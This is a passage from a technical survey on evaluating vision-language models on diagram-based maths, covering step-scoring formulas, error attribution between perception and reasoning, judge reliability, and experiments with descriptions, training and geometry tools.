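The scoring is generous because a model gets credit if any of three attempts is right. GPT-6 Astra's score of 65.6% would mean a success rate of about 30% per attempt if its attempts were independent (1 − 0.7³ = 0.657), or 65.6% if it always gave the same answer. The true rate is between these two figures.

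Counting scores depend heavily on the choice of questions. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 62.4% of the counting questions correctly on PerceptionBench but 10.7% on HumanSightBench, where the highest counting score was GPT-6 Astra's 27.5%. One HumanSightBench question asks how many rings have exactly the same colour as a marked one. The correct answer is 106, and four models gave answers ranging from 16 to 171.

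That question requires no mathematical knowledge, but the solver has to keep track of which rings it has counted. Su and colleagues acknowledge that their checks do not prove that perception caused an error. A model can also misunderstand the task, lose count or give its answer in the wrong form.

### Geometry without written reasoning

Another way to remove reasoning is to forbid the model from writing it down. *NoReGeo*, by Abdullaeva, Vasiliuk and colleagues, uses 2,500 elementary geometry problems of 25 types, such as whether three points lie on a line or where the midpoint of a segment is. The model must answer in a fixed format without intermediate steps. A numerical answer counts as correct if it is within 0.5 of the reference.

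Each problem comes in three formats. The text format gives the coordinates of the points, the dotted format shows the labelled points on a grid, and the full format adds the lines between them. The table gives the average score for each format across the models tested.

| Kind of problem | Coordinates as text | Dots | Full figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic coordinate tasks | 32.4% | 19.2% | 53.4% |
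| Circle properties | 59.4% | 51.5% | 71.0% |
| Symmetry | 65.4% | 50.0% | 68.9% |
| Comparing areas | 55.1% | 33.6% | 50.6% |
| Parallel and perpendicular lines | 51.6% | 48.8% | 49.7% |

Full figures helped most where the drawn lines make the answer visible. For example, a drawn straight line is much easier to recognise than the alignment of three separate dots. Qwen2.5-VL-7B correctly judged whether three points were on one line 51% of the time from dots alone, about what guessing would give, and every time from the full figure.

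Models scored about the same with full figures as with dots on questions about parallel and perpendicular lines. These are yes-or-no questions, and average scores near 50% in both formats mean that most models were guessing. The result is therefore weak evidence for Abdullaeva and colleagues' view that dots already carry enough information for such tasks.

On multiple-choice problems, people who saw only the dots scored about 74.5%, and the best model scored about 65%. The ban on written steps makes the result hard to interpret as a measure of perception, because a model that reads the coordinates correctly may still be unable to find the centre of a triangle's inscribed circle in one step.

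The published results also seem to contain a copying error. The 13 scores for LLaVA-Mini, given full figures, are identical to those for Qwen2.5-7B, a text-only model given coordinates as text. At least one of the two rows must be wrong.

### What the vision encoder already contains

A model might answer a question about a figure incorrectly because its vision encoder lost the information or because its language model failed to use it. A linear probe can help distinguish these causes. It is a simple classifier trained to predict one property, such as whether two lines are parallel, from the encoder's vectors. If it succeeds, the vectors must contain that information in an accessible form.

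Abdullaeva and colleagues trained probes on CLIP ViT-B/32, an encoder that OpenAI released in 2021, for eight yes-or-no tasks with 10,000 images each. With full figures and the encoder unchanged, the probes averaged 92.6% accuracy. When the encoder was also trained, average accuracy rose to 97.4%.

The results were weaker with dots, at 72.9% for the unchanged encoder and 83.9% for the adapted one. Probes trained on full figures scored only about 60% on dots, so they had learned to recognise drawn lines and shapes rather than the positions of the points.

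With full figures, the unchanged encoder scored lowest on perpendicular segments, at 68%, and scored 100% on whether a single marked angle was a right angle. On average, the probes correctly answered about 84% of the questions about parallel lines, perpendicular lines and right angles, compared with 63% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the same kinds of questions.

The researchers conclude that vision encoders hold geometric information that multimodal models do not use. This is plausible, since training only Qwen3-VL-8B's language model closed most of its gap on printed problems. But a probe has an advantage because it is trained on thousands of examples of one task, while the multimodal model answers without that training. The probe scores are also for CLIP, whereas Qwen2.5-VL uses a different encoder.

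### Low perception scores and high contest scores

GPT-5.6 Sol scored 59.7% on PerceptionBench and 95.8% on MATH-Vision without tools. If a MATH-Vision problem required four facts from its figure, and the model read each correctly 60% of the time, it would read all four correctly only 13% of the time. MATH-Vision problems must therefore require easier or less frequent reading of figures than PerceptionBench does.

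Easier figures probably explain much of the difference. GPT-6 Astra's accuracy on HumanSightBench varied widely with the material. It got 89.9% of the questions on shapes right and 78.7% of those on charts, but 27.5% of those on counting. This evidence is indirect, because the questions were not designed to match contest figures.

The size of the important details may also matter, and Yao and colleagues have partly tested this. They trained Qwen3.8-27B to find targets such as buttons in screenshots, using a tool that crops part of an image and enlarges it up to four times. Its PerceptionBench score rose from 46.6% to 59.7%, although none of the training questions were like those in PerceptionBench.

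They then edited the records of these sessions and had the trained model answer again. It scored 52.2% with the same crops at their original size and 49.9% with only the crops' coordinates. Enlargement therefore seems to account for more than half of the gain, though the edits may have confused the model, because its earlier reasoning referred to images that were now smaller or missing. Even with enlarged crops it missed 40% of the questions, so small details are only part of the problem.

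A model may also not need the figure, because the problem's text often repeats the information in it. The test without pictures by Liu, Du and colleagues gives little evidence of whether current models need the figure, since GPT-4o solved few MATH-Vision problems even with the pictures.

Some misreadings don't affect the answer, and the model corrects others later. Kanade and Ganu found perception errors in correct answers from a 2024 model working on puzzles, so the share of correct answers with such errors could be quite different for a current model on contest problems.

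Familiarity can also raise contest scores without better perception, and the redrawn MathLens diagrams test this directly. On these diagrams, o3 and Vision-R1 lost 5 to 9 points, which is too little to explain a 36-point difference between two benchmarks, even if familiarity caused the entire loss.

Testers could distinguish between the explanations by applying the method MathLens uses for textbook geometry to MATH-Vision. They would write perception questions about the facts each solution needs and compare the model's answers with its final score. If GPT-5.6 Sol answered nearly all of these questions correctly, its low score on PerceptionBench would reflect harder pictures. If it missed many, it would be solving the MATH-Vision problems without fully reading the figures.

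## Marking the steps and naming the error

A written solution often contains the mistake that led to a wrong answer, so researchers can read it to look for the cause. Some mark each step, while others sort whole solutions by type of error, such as a misread figure or a faulty argument. A benchmark produces thousands of solutions, so another model usually does the marking, and the results depend on how well that model reads diagrams and follows arguments.

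### Marks for each step

The MathVerse step scores given earlier come from a two-model method. GPT-4 first reads a solution and lists its key steps, such as facts taken from the figure, intermediate results and important inferences. Zhang and colleagues gave it only the solution, because a model that also saw the question might solve the problem itself, and its answer might influence the list. They also gave it no standard set of steps, since a problem can have several valid solutions.

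GPT-4V then receives these steps with the question, the diagram and the reference answer. It marks each step 1 (correct) or 0 (wrong), and the score combines the steps with the final answer:

score = 0.7 × (correct steps ÷ all steps) + 0.3 × (1 if the final answer is right, 0 if not)

Suppose a model solves the triangle item in four steps. It identifies the right angle at B, reads 5 and 13 on the correct sides and writes BC² = 13² − 5², but calculates 154 instead of 144 and answers 12.4. Three of the four steps are right and the answer is wrong, so the score is 0.7 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.525, whereas final-answer accuracy would be 0.

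Averaged over the five MathVerse versions that include a diagram, GPT-4V scored 54.4 in 2024 with its steps marked and 39.4 on final answers alone. The scoring formula implies that about 61% of its steps were right. Even if every step in its right answers was correct, about a third of the steps in its wrong answers must also have been correct.

Step scores can also differ between models with nearly the same accuracy. Two open models, G-LLaVA and InternLM-XComposer2, answered 16.6% and 16.5% of the problems correctly, but their step scores were 15.7 and 25.9. By the same calculation, about 15% of G-LLaVA's steps and 30% of InternLM-XComposer2's were right.

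### What the weighting hides

Very different solutions can get similar scores. The table applies the formula to four possible solutions of the triangle item.

| Solution | Steps right | Final answer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One arithmetic slip near the end | 3 of 4 | Wrong | 0.53 |
| The same slip, with four obvious statements added | 7 of 8 | Wrong | 0.61 |
| Right angle misread, but 12 recalled from the well-known 5-12-13 triangle | 1 of 3 | Right | 0.53 |
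| Every step right, but the answer copied wrongly | 4 of 4 | Wrong | 0.70 |

The solution with a small slip and the one that relies on memory score almost the same. Adding obvious statements raises the score, which gives longer solutions an advantage. The formula also has no rule for marking a step that follows correctly from an earlier mistake. If a judge marks every such step wrong, a solution can lose most of its marks because of one early misreading.

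The formula also does not penalise missing steps. *Beyond Final Answers* (2026) describes CRYSTAL, a benchmark that measures both how many of a model's steps are right and how fully they cover the reasoning a problem needs. All 20 models scored 1.2 to 5.3 times higher on correctness than on coverage. In one example, a model reached the right answer to a geometry problem by a calculation shortcut and never checked the geometry.

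The same work describes a chart problem in which a model planned the right five steps but got two numbers wrong. It calculated an average of 9.5% when the true value was 6.294%, and read a data point as 13.5% when it was 5.633%. Under MathVerse's formula, this solution would score 0.42. Solutions with a sound plan but wrong data were more common than solutions with fully correct reasoning.

### Right answers with wrong steps

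In 15.3% of the text-dominant MathVerse problems, GPT-4V gave the right answer with partly or wholly wrong reasoning. It got about 55% of these problems right, so roughly 28% of its right answers came with flawed reasoning.

This is close to the 29% that Kanade and Ganu found when they checked Claude Sonnet 3.5's correct answers by hand for perception errors. Of their 150 puzzles, 135 were pattern-completion tasks, which need little specialist knowledge. The model got 41% of the puzzles right, and only 54.8% of its correct answers were free of perception, reasoning and arithmetic errors.

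These percentages are consistent with 62 correct answers, of which 18 contained a perception error and 34 contained no error. Because the sample is so small, the 29% has a margin of error of about 11 points. At least 10 other correct answers had only reasoning or arithmetic errors, so the score also hid flaws other than misreading.

Guessing could explain much of this. If the model guessed whenever it couldn't solve a puzzle, about 36% of its correct answers would be lucky with five options per puzzle, and about 48% with four. Kanade and Ganu found errors in 45% of the correct answers, which is within that range. The 29% may therefore be specific to hard multiple-choice puzzles. A current model that solves most of the problems on a test would have far fewer lucky answers.

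Kanade and Ganu also wrote a simple perception question for each puzzle, such as how many triangles the figure contains. In several cases models solved the puzzle but failed this question. These failures support the hand marking because they don't depend on anyone's reading of the written solution.

### Which error caused the failure

Error attribution means assigning each wrong answer to one cause. Common categories are perception, reasoning, knowledge (a false fact or a missing formula) and extraction, where the solution is right but the scoring program misreads the answer because of its format.

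A solution often contains several wrong statements that follow from one mistake. If a model reads the 13 in the triangle as 18, it writes BC² = 18² − 5² = 299 and answers 17.3, although its reasoning is sound. The earliest error should therefore be the one counted, as it was in the design of PerceptionBench.

A drawback of labeling each solution by its first error is that solutions with both kinds of error usually count as perception failures, since reading the figure usually comes before reasoning. Suppose a model misreads 20% of the figures and independently makes a reasoning error on 30% of the problems. If either error makes the answer wrong, the model fails 44 problems in 100, 14 from misreading alone, 24 from reasoning alone and 6 from both.

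| Case | Perception errors | Reasoning errors | Perception's share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earliest error counts | 20 | 24 | 45% |
| Latest error counts | 14 | 30 | 32% |
| Earliest error counts, after training halves the reasoning errors | 20 | 12 | 63% |

The earliest-error rule attributes 20 failures to perception, but perfect reading would fix only 14 of them, because the other 6 also contain a reasoning error. A cause's share of failures can mislead. In the last row, perception's share rises from 45% to 63%, although the model reads exactly as well as before.

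This effect probably explains part of a result in *ThinkWise* (2026), which trains a model to decide when it needs to think at length. The paper sorted 200 failures from each model into four types and compared their shares. After the training, perception errors fell by 8.4 points and "ineffective deep reasoning", in which the argument drifts away from the picture, fell by 6.1. Reasoning errors rose by 5.9 points and calculation errors by 8.5. The shares must add up to 100%, so when some fall others have to rise, and the result doesn't show that the model reasoned or calculated worse.

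### Perception errors before and after training

In *Seeing with You*, Miao, Jia and colleagues (2026) used the earliest-error rule to compare two ways of training Qwen2.5-VL-7B. GPT-5.1 received each wrong response with the image, question and reference answer, and chose one of five labels: perception, reasoning, knowledge, extraction or other. The researchers instructed it to choose perception if a misreading had caused the later mistakes. They combined the last three labels because these were rare.

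Ordinary reinforcement learning, which mainly rewards the right final answer, reduced perception errors on We-Math by only 7.6% and reasoning errors by much more. In the proposed method, the model first describes the relevant parts of the picture and then solves the problem using that description, earning a separate reward for descriptions that lead to right answers. This method reduced perception errors by 39.2% and reasoning errors by 23.8%.

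Because both kinds of error fell, these figures are presumably changes in the number of errors, so they avoid the problem with shares. Miao and colleagues don't report checking GPT-5.1's labels against people's, though. GPT-5.1 labelled the errors of all the models, so a constant bias would affect them equally. But the new training also makes the model write down what it sees, which should make misreadings easier for GPT-5.1 to find. If so, perception errors may have fallen by more than the labels suggest.

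### One mistake, several labels

Studies use different error categories, so the same mistake can get a different label in each. For example, the model in the first section correctly sees the right angle at B but writes BC² = 13² + 5². GPT-5.1 would probably label this a reasoning error under Miao and colleagues' instructions. In *MMErroR* (Shi, Xie and colleagues, 2026), it might be a knowledge error, the category for misapplied formulas. Chung and colleagues would call it an integration error if the model passed their separate tests.

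Other studies divide up perception or add stages. *IVR-R1* (Li, Hao and colleagues, 2026) separates "vision errors" from "hallucinations", many of which other researchers would count as perception errors. MathVerse has a separate category for calculation errors, which Miao and colleagues include in reasoning. Comparing perception's share of errors across papers is therefore unreliable.

*CogFlow* (2026) adds a stage between perception and reasoning, called internalization, in which the model turns what it has seen into usable facts. Training rewards aimed at perception reduced perception errors only modestly and reasoning errors by more. *CogFlow* attributes this to the links between the stages, since better perception also helps the reasoning that follows. A fall in one kind of error therefore doesn't show which skill the training improved.

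### How reliable the judges are

Models are good at judging whether an answer is right. For *Diagram-MMU* (2026), a benchmark of scientific diagrams, three people and a model judge marked the same 200 answers. The judge agreed with the majority of the people in 97.5% of cases, with a kappa of 0.937 out of a possible 1. Agreement among the people was 0.915. The judge's kappa fell to 0.839 on the 70 most subjective answers.

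Naming the error is much harder. Shi and colleagues had GPT-5 plant a single error in each of many worked solutions, then asked models to classify each error as one of perception, knowledge, reasoning or misunderstanding the question. Gemini 3 Pro did best, classifying 66.65% correctly. Human experts scored between 76% and 90%, and random guessing scored 23%. The models scored about the same on the mathematics and logic items as they did overall.

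Real solutions are probably harder to label than these. The models were told that each solution contained an error, and Shi and colleagues allowed only one error per solution to keep the labels clear. Even so, experts approved only 3,929 of the 10,000 solutions in the first round of checks. They rejected solutions that were incoherent, had the wrong label or contained an error that fitted more than one category.

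Models were also better at solving the original problem when they had correctly named its planted error. A judge is therefore likely to be least reliable on problems it can't solve, which matters most when the tested model is as strong as the judge. Qian and colleagues found with PRISM-Bench that finding the first wrong step is difficult too.

A judge that looks for errors in general may report too many. In *How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?* (2026), GPT-4o and human annotators both marked 120 model responses about scientific figures. The annotators found missing visual features in 11 responses, while GPT-4o found them in 110. GPT-4o agreed with the annotators more closely on wrong numbers, with an F1 score of 0.70 (1 would mean identical labels).

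Judges seem to do better with narrower tasks. *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (2025) compared one general judge with five specialised ones on text-only maths. One of the five checked the final answer, and each of the others looked for one kind of flaw in the steps. The general judge agreed poorly with people on 80 examples, while the specialised judges reached an F1 score of 0.93.

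When a problem includes a diagram, the judge may misread it too. Zhang and colleagues noticed that GPT-4V sometimes misread graphs of functions and marked these problems inconsistently, so they added written information about the graphs. If the judge misreads a diagram in the same way as the tested model, it will miss the perception error and may record a reasoning error instead, which makes perception errors look rarer than they are.

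*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a test of intuitive visual reasoning, used Claude Opus 5 to sort 8,573 failures from 24 models into eleven causes, plus a label for missing answers. The judge worked from the question, the reference answer and the model's answer. On tasks that at least five models failed, it gave the same cause for a median of 80% of the models that failed. The task may determine how models fail, but the judge may also have inferred the cause from the question and reference answer, which were the same for every model.

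Human raters also disagree, and how much depends on the task. In *Seeing the Big Picture* (2025), two expert maths teachers rated pupils' mathematical drawings and agreed on about 76% of them (kappa 0.45). The researchers thought experts could reasonably disagree about 10 to 20 of the 150 drawings.

Agreement was higher in *DyCo-RL* (2026), with a kappa of 0.85. Annotators labeled passages in 200 wrong solutions to MathVerse and MATH-Vision problems as reading the figure or reasoning, and as correct or wrong. They disagreed mostly about passages where the solution moved from reading the figure to reasoning.

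### When the written steps aren't the real ones

Even a perfect judge can only mark what the model wrote. A model can describe a figure wrongly and still get the right answer from the visual tokens, the wording of the question or memory. *Journey Before Destination* (2025) finds only a weak link between whether the steps are faithful to the picture and whether the answer is right. Some answers have no steps to mark, like the very short ones that Sun and colleagues got when they showed problems as images.

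Ding and colleagues therefore ask the model extra questions instead of relying on the written solution. They test seeing by asking it to draw a box around every instance of the object in question, and thinking by asking the original question with a written description in place of the picture. A wrong answer is a "see error" if the boxes are wrong, and a "think error" if the boxes are right but the model also fails from the description. If the model passes both tests and still answers the original question wrongly, the error is "seen, not used", which is close to an integration error.

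The method also divides correct answers into "genuine" ones, where the boxes are correct too, and ones that are "right without seeing". The table shows results for Qwen3-VL-8B, limited to 256 visual tokens and without chain of thought, on three sets of questions about ordinary objects.

| Outcome | Is an object present? | Small objects in large photographs | Counting parts of edited pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
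| Genuine | 75.4% | 22.5% | 2.1% |
| Right without seeing | 10.7% | 36.6% | 2.1% |
| Seen, not used | 2.1% | 2.6% | 26.5% |
| Think error | Not tested | Not tested | 0.0% |
| See error | 11.8% | 38.2% | 69.3% |

The edited pictures show familiar things with a detail changed, such as a pig with an extra leg. Ding and colleagues compared the model's responses to the edited picture and the original, and defined use as

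USE = P(the answer changes, given that the boxes change).

This rate was only 10.9% for Qwen3-VL-8B. The model usually gave the same answer for both pictures, even when it drew a different number of boxes. When it had its own boxes available before answering, the rate rose to 60.9%. Final-answer accuracy would have recorded only a wrong count, and a judge reading the answer could easily have called the error a misreading.

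Drawing a correct box is a separate skill from finding the object, though. InternVL3.5-8B drew correct boxes for only 0.5% of the questions about small objects, but it answered 52.9% of them correctly with the image and 35.1% without it. It must have used more of the image than its boxes indicated, so the label "right without seeing" is too strong for many of its correct answers.

Geometry figures contain no objects to draw boxes around, so on MathVerse the researchers used only descriptions. Answering directly, Qwen3-VL-8B failed 220 of 436 problems from MathVerse's text-only version, which suggests a thinking failure. Chain of thought raised its accuracy on the picture versions of those 220 problems from 32.3% to 68.2%, while more visual tokens raised it only to 34.1%. The thinking-failure label therefore matched the remedy that worked better, even though some of the text-only versions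 leave out part of the figure.

The evidence for errors in perception is weaker. The model solved another 67 problems from the text-only version but failed them when given its own description of the figure, which suggests that it had misread the figure. Yet it solved 56.7% of these from the picture itself, so a model can describe a figure poorly and still read it well enough to solve the problem.

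## Experiments that change one skill and watch the score

Researchers can test whether a wrong answer comes from a perception error by removing the suspected cause. If a model fails a problem because it misreads the figure, it should solve the problem once it has the right facts. Some researchers therefore give the model a correct description of the figure, while others train one skill or supply tools that do part of the work. They then compare scores on the same items before and after the change. If little else changed, the difference is better evidence of the cause than a single score.

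The first section's formula, P(correct) = p·r + (1 − p)·g, predicts how far the score should move when p (correct reading), r (correct solving) or g (a right answer after a misreading) changes. If an experiment raises p by Δp and r by Δr and leaves g alone, then

change in score = Δp·(r − g) + p·Δr + Δp·Δr.

Better reading therefore helps only to the extent that the model can solve what it reads. With g = 0.2, raising p from 0.5 to 0.9 adds 28 points if r is 0.9, but only 8 points if r is 0.4. Better reasoning helps in proportion to p. Because of the last term, improving both skills together adds more than the sum of the separate gains.

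### Correct descriptions for IQ puzzles

*VRIQ* (Khezresmaeilzadeh, Zhong and Psounis, 2026) tested 21 models on 1,391 multiple-choice puzzles like those in IQ tests, such as completing a grid of pictures or finding the odd one out. Some puzzles use geometric shapes and others use everyday objects. People scored 90.3% on the shape puzzles and 97.7% on the object puzzles. The best model on shapes, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 70.9%, and the best on objects, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 78.2%.

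For 209 of the object puzzles, the researchers prepared descriptions of every panel that did not reveal the rule or the answer. They had five models describe each puzzle and then solve it in the same response. GPT-5.2 judged whether each model's description was correct, and it agreed with human annotators 92.8% of the time. Three of the models then tried the puzzles again with the prepared descriptions alongside the picture. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the published percentages.

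| Model | Score | Own description right | Score after a right description | Score after a wrong description | Score with the correct description supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 26.8% | 12.0% | 52.0% | 23% | 48% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 51.7% | 62.2% | 69.2% | 23% | 66% |
| GPT-4o | 84.7% | 92.3% | 90.7% | 13% | 88% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.9% | 85.6% | 91.1% | 90% | Not tested |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.0% | 84.7% | 88.1% | 88% | Not tested |

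The formula predicts the scores of the three older models well. If a model's description shows whether it read the puzzle correctly, then giving the model a correct description sets p to 1, and its score should rise to r, the figure in the fourth column. The actual scores were slightly lower than r, but within 3 or 4 points of it, probably because the puzzles that a model describes wrongly are also harder to solve.

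The gains were also largest on the types of puzzle that the models had described least accurately. Qwen2.5-VL-7B described 30% of the sequence puzzles correctly, 70% of the grids and 84% of the odd-one-out puzzles. Giving it correct descriptions raised its scores by 28, 10 and 4 points, respectively. Even with these descriptions, it failed about a third of all the puzzles, so perception was only part of its problem.

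The two newest models answered correctly about as often after a wrong description as after a correct one. They may have seen more than they wrote down, or solved the puzzle before writing the description. For these models, the description is a poor measure of p, and according to the formula, a correct description would add almost nothing to the score.

Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues caution that a supplied description both corrects misreadings and puts the facts into words, which models often use better than pictures. The gains are therefore an upper estimate of what better perception alone would bring.

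The study also varied the amount of reasoning, which leaves the vision encoder unchanged. Increasing GPT-5.6 Sol's effort from medium to high raised its average score from 67.3% to 70.9% on shapes and from 66.1% to 67.0% on objects. It gained 15 points on sequences of shapes and 13 on finding the odd shape out, but lost about 5 on three-dimensional puzzles. Each setting was run only once, so the smaller changes may be noise.

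### A strong reader paired with a weak reasoner

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) is a set of puzzles in which a solver works out a rule from pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. Many people treat it as a test of reasoning. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) suspected in *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning* that models fail such puzzles mainly because they misread the pictures.

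The experiment used three datasets in the style of ARC. Mini-ARC has small coloured grids, Bongard-LOGO asks which line drawings share a concept, and ACRE asks which objects make a board light up. A model first described each picture separately, so that the descriptions could not reveal a rule linking several pictures. It then attempted the puzzle with these descriptions added.

With image descriptions, GPT-4o's score rose from 8.1% to 20.1% on Mini-ARC and from 62% to 73% on Bongard-LOGO. The score of LLaVA-1.5, a small open model from 2023, rose from 22% to 34.5% on ACRE. Wang and colleagues credit these gains entirely to perception, because the descriptions don't make the rule easier to find. But the prompts also told the model which features to describe, such as objects and their colours, which helps it choose the right facts.

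In a second experiment, which gives better evidence, GPT-4o described the images and LLaVA-1.5 reasoned from the descriptions. The score on ACRE rose from 34.5% to 82.5%, not far below the 93% that GPT-4o scored alone. LLaVA-1.5 did the reasoning in both cases, so the 48-point gain came from better descriptions, and the weaker model could reason well enough on this task when it had them.

The researchers also sorted failures by their earliest error, in samples of 50 Mini-ARC and 100 Bongard-LOGO tasks. After GPT-4o added descriptions, perception errors fell from 71 to 37 across the two samples, but reasoning errors rose from 11 to 27. Almost half of the drop in perception errors therefore produced no additional correct answers, because those tasks still failed on a reasoning error.

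Neither study uses school mathematics. A puzzle about which object lights a board needs no theorem or calculation, so r can be high even for a weak model. The same treatment can raise scores much less in geometry. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored only 5.7 points higher on MathLens when given a full description in place of the diagram.

### Training a model to read diagrams

A description helps with one problem at a time, whereas training could improve how a model reads every figure. *Math Blind* first measured how well models read diagrams, using 1,609 questions that need almost no reasoning. The questions ask for the name of a shape, the number of shapes, the relation between two lines, or the position of a shape. The position questions, called grounding, ask for the coordinates of a box around the shape. An answer counts as correct if the area its box shares with the true box is at least 65% of the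 area the two boxes cover together.

Most models failed at grounding. On plane geometry, GPT-4o scored 1.1% and Qwen2.5-VL-32B scored zero. Models also relied more on the text than on the drawing. When the prompt stated a false relation, such as that two parallel lines were perpendicular, GPT-4o's accuracy on relations fell from 62.5% to 38.0%. Larger models were only slightly better at reading the drawings. Increasing Qwen2-VL from 7 to 72 billion parameters raised its MathVista score by 22 points but its score on these questions by only 8.

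The researchers then trained three models on diagrams written out as graphs. Each shape is a node, with its name and the coordinates of its box, and each relation between shapes is an edge. For the triangle from the first section, such a record would count one shape, name it as triangle ABC, give its box and state that AB is perpendicular to BC. A program drew the diagrams, so the records are exact. *Math Blind* gives these scores before and after the training:

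| | SVE-Math-DeepSeek-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding, plane geometry | 3.6% → 82.9% | 18.5% → 82.6% | 0.0% → 84.0% |
| All plane geometry reading | 35.4% → 84.6% | 44.0% → 78.5% | 43.3% → 77.9% |
| MathVerse | 24.3% → 28.1% | 49.2% → 52.8% | 54.8% → 57.3% |
| MathVista | 48.7% → 51.3% | 68.2% → 70.3% | 74.7% → 76.9% |
| GeoQA | 72.8% → 76.2% | 76.4% → 79.6% | 82.9% → 85.3% |
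| MATH-Vision | 14.4% → 16.6% | 25.1% → 27.3% | 31.9% → 33.3% |

The paper's headline 79% gain in grounding is a gain of 79 percentage points by the first model in the table. The paper describes the effect on the four reasoning benchmarks as 3–4%, and the gains there range from 1.4 to 3.8 percentage points.

### Why the reasoning scores moved so little

Part of the answer is that maths problems rarely need the skill that grounding tasks test. A solver has to know that the 13 belongs to AC, but doesn't have to give the corners of a box around the triangle. Before the training, Qwen2.5-VL-32B drew no acceptable boxes but still solved 82.9% of GeoQA. Much of the 84-point gain may come from practice at writing coordinates in the required form. The four tasks also leave out reading lengths and angles, which many geometry problems require.

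The training and test diagrams also came from the same drawing program, so the test diagrams resembled those used in training. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, grounding rose only from 0% to 12.9% in solid geometry, which the training did not cover, and from 3.2% to 4.9% on charts and line plots.

Weak reasoning also limits the gain from better reading, which is small by the formula when r is around 0.4. On MathLens, Qwen2.5-VL-7B could have gained about 6 points from perfect reading, so a gain of 3.6 on MathVerse is not small for this model.

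*Math Blind* suggests that a model can get better at reading diagrams without getting better at maths. The researchers built three versions of SVE-Math-DeepSeek that differed only in the data for an early training stage, which links pictures to captions. All three then had the same later training, including questions about reading diagrams. The first version scored 78.1% on reading plane geometry diagrams, up from the original model's 35.4%, but 23.3% on MathVerse, down from 24.3%. The other two scored 79.6% and 84.6% on reading, and 25.2% and 28.1% on MathVerse.

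The gains on GeoQA are also puzzling because GPT-4o solved nearly as many of its problems without the pictures as with them, so reading the pictures better should hardly matter. Yet all three models gained 2 to 3 points, about as much as on the other benchmarks. Some of the improvement may come from extra practice with geometry vocabulary.

Better reading also does nothing for failures of integration, which *CogFlow* describes as neglected in earlier work on perception.

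Perception may matter more as preparation for other training. A model trained by reinforcement on final answers alone gets no reward for sound reasoning about a figure it has misread. *GeoPQA* (2025) describes training Qwen2.5-VL-3B first to read geometric figures and then to reason, which improved its geometric reasoning by 9.7% compared with training on reasoning directly. The formula predicts this pattern, since a gain in r counts in proportion to p.

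### Training on text alone

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *X-REASONER*, further trained the multimodal model Qwen2.5-VL-7B without showing it any images. They first trained it to imitate DeepSeek-R1's long solutions to 114,000 questions in maths, science and coding, then used reinforcement learning on 57,000 maths questions.

The model improved on questions with pictures, with its score rising from 62.8% to 69.0% on MathVista and from 25.0% to 29.6% on MATH-Vision. It scored higher on MathVista than several models of similar size that other groups had trained on pictures.

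Training on text could also have made the model better at text shortcuts, which would raise g as well as r. To check, Liu and colleagues had the original and the trained model answer each question three times without the image. They removed the questions that the models consistently solved this way, 257 of 1,000 in MathVista and 448 of 3,040 in MATH-Vision.

| Benchmark | All items: before → after | Items that need the picture: before → after |
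|---|---|---|
| MathVista | 62.8% → 69.0% | 57.9% → 60.6% |
| MATH-Vision | 25.0% → 29.6% | 18.6% → 21.8% |

On both benchmarks, the trained model improved on items that needed the picture, but these accounted for only part of its total gain. On MathVista it solved 62 more items than the original model, and only about 20 of those needed the picture. If the two sets of scores come from comparable runs, about two thirds of the improvement came from questions that the text alone could answer. On MATH-Vision, about 60% of the improvement was on items that needed the picture.

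The subject of the training text affected how much the score rose. In a separate test, reinforcement learning on maths questions raised the original model's MATH-Vision score from 24.7% to 28.1%, while the same method on medical exam questions raised it to 26.2%. The maths training also nearly doubled the length of the model's answers, from 293 to 580 words.

In the MathLens comparison, text examples helped much less with diagrams than with descriptions, so these results don't show that reasoning learned from text transfers fully to pictures. Training on images of printed problems, as in TIGER, is one way to narrow that difference.

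Pictures can also help as part of the solution. *MathCanvas* (2025) trained a model to draw its own diagrams while it reasons. A copy trained on only the text of the same solutions scored 3.5 points lower. When the researchers stopped the full model from drawing during the test, it still scored 1.0 point above that copy. Most of the advantage therefore came from drawing while solving, and the rest from seeing drawings in training.

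### Tools that draw and measure

A tool can take over work that a model does badly. *Draw2Think* (Hu, Du and colleagues, 2026) connected Gemini 3 Flash to GeoGebra, a geometry program in which lines and points obey exact relations. The model has 92 commands for drawing, measuring and formatting. In each of up to 30 rounds, it issues a few commands and receives the result or an error message.

For the triangle item, the model would place A, B and C with a right angle at B, set AB to 5 and AC to 13, and ask the program for the length of BC. The program returns 12, so the model doesn't need to use Pythagoras' theorem. This replaces a large part of the reasoning, but the model still has to read the figure. If it reads the 13 as an 18, the program solves the misread triangle correctly and returns about 17.3 instead of 12.

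Hu and colleagues ran the same model with and without the program. They counted the problems the model solved only with the program and those it solved only without it.

| Benchmark | Problems | Alone | With GeoGebra | Rescued | Broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardest level of SolidGeo | 177 | 59.9% | 76.3% | 36 | 7 |
| MathVerse, solid geometry | 119 | 82.4% | 88.2% | 10 | 3 |
| GeoSketch | 390 | 81.8% | 85.9% | 26 | 10 |
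| MathVerse, plane geometry | 510 | 87.5% | 91.0% | 29 | 11 |
| OlympiadBench | 112 | 89.3% | 89.3% | 4 | 4 |
| Geometry3K | 601 | 98.2% | 95.3% | 6 | 23 |
| PGPS9K | 1,000 | 94.5% | 90.5% | 13 | 53 |

The program helped most in solid geometry, where a model otherwise has to picture a 3D shape from a flat drawing. It lowered scores on two textbook collections where the model already solved almost every problem, because each extra command was another chance to make a mistake.

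Exact measurement accounts for much of the benefit. When Hu and colleagues removed the measuring commands and kept the drawing ones, accuracy on 379 problems fell from 96.3% to 92.1%. They also checked the drawings the model built for 256 problems. About 96% of the individual relations were right, and 84% of the drawings had every relation right. They attribute the remaining failures mainly to unclear figures and poor construction plans.

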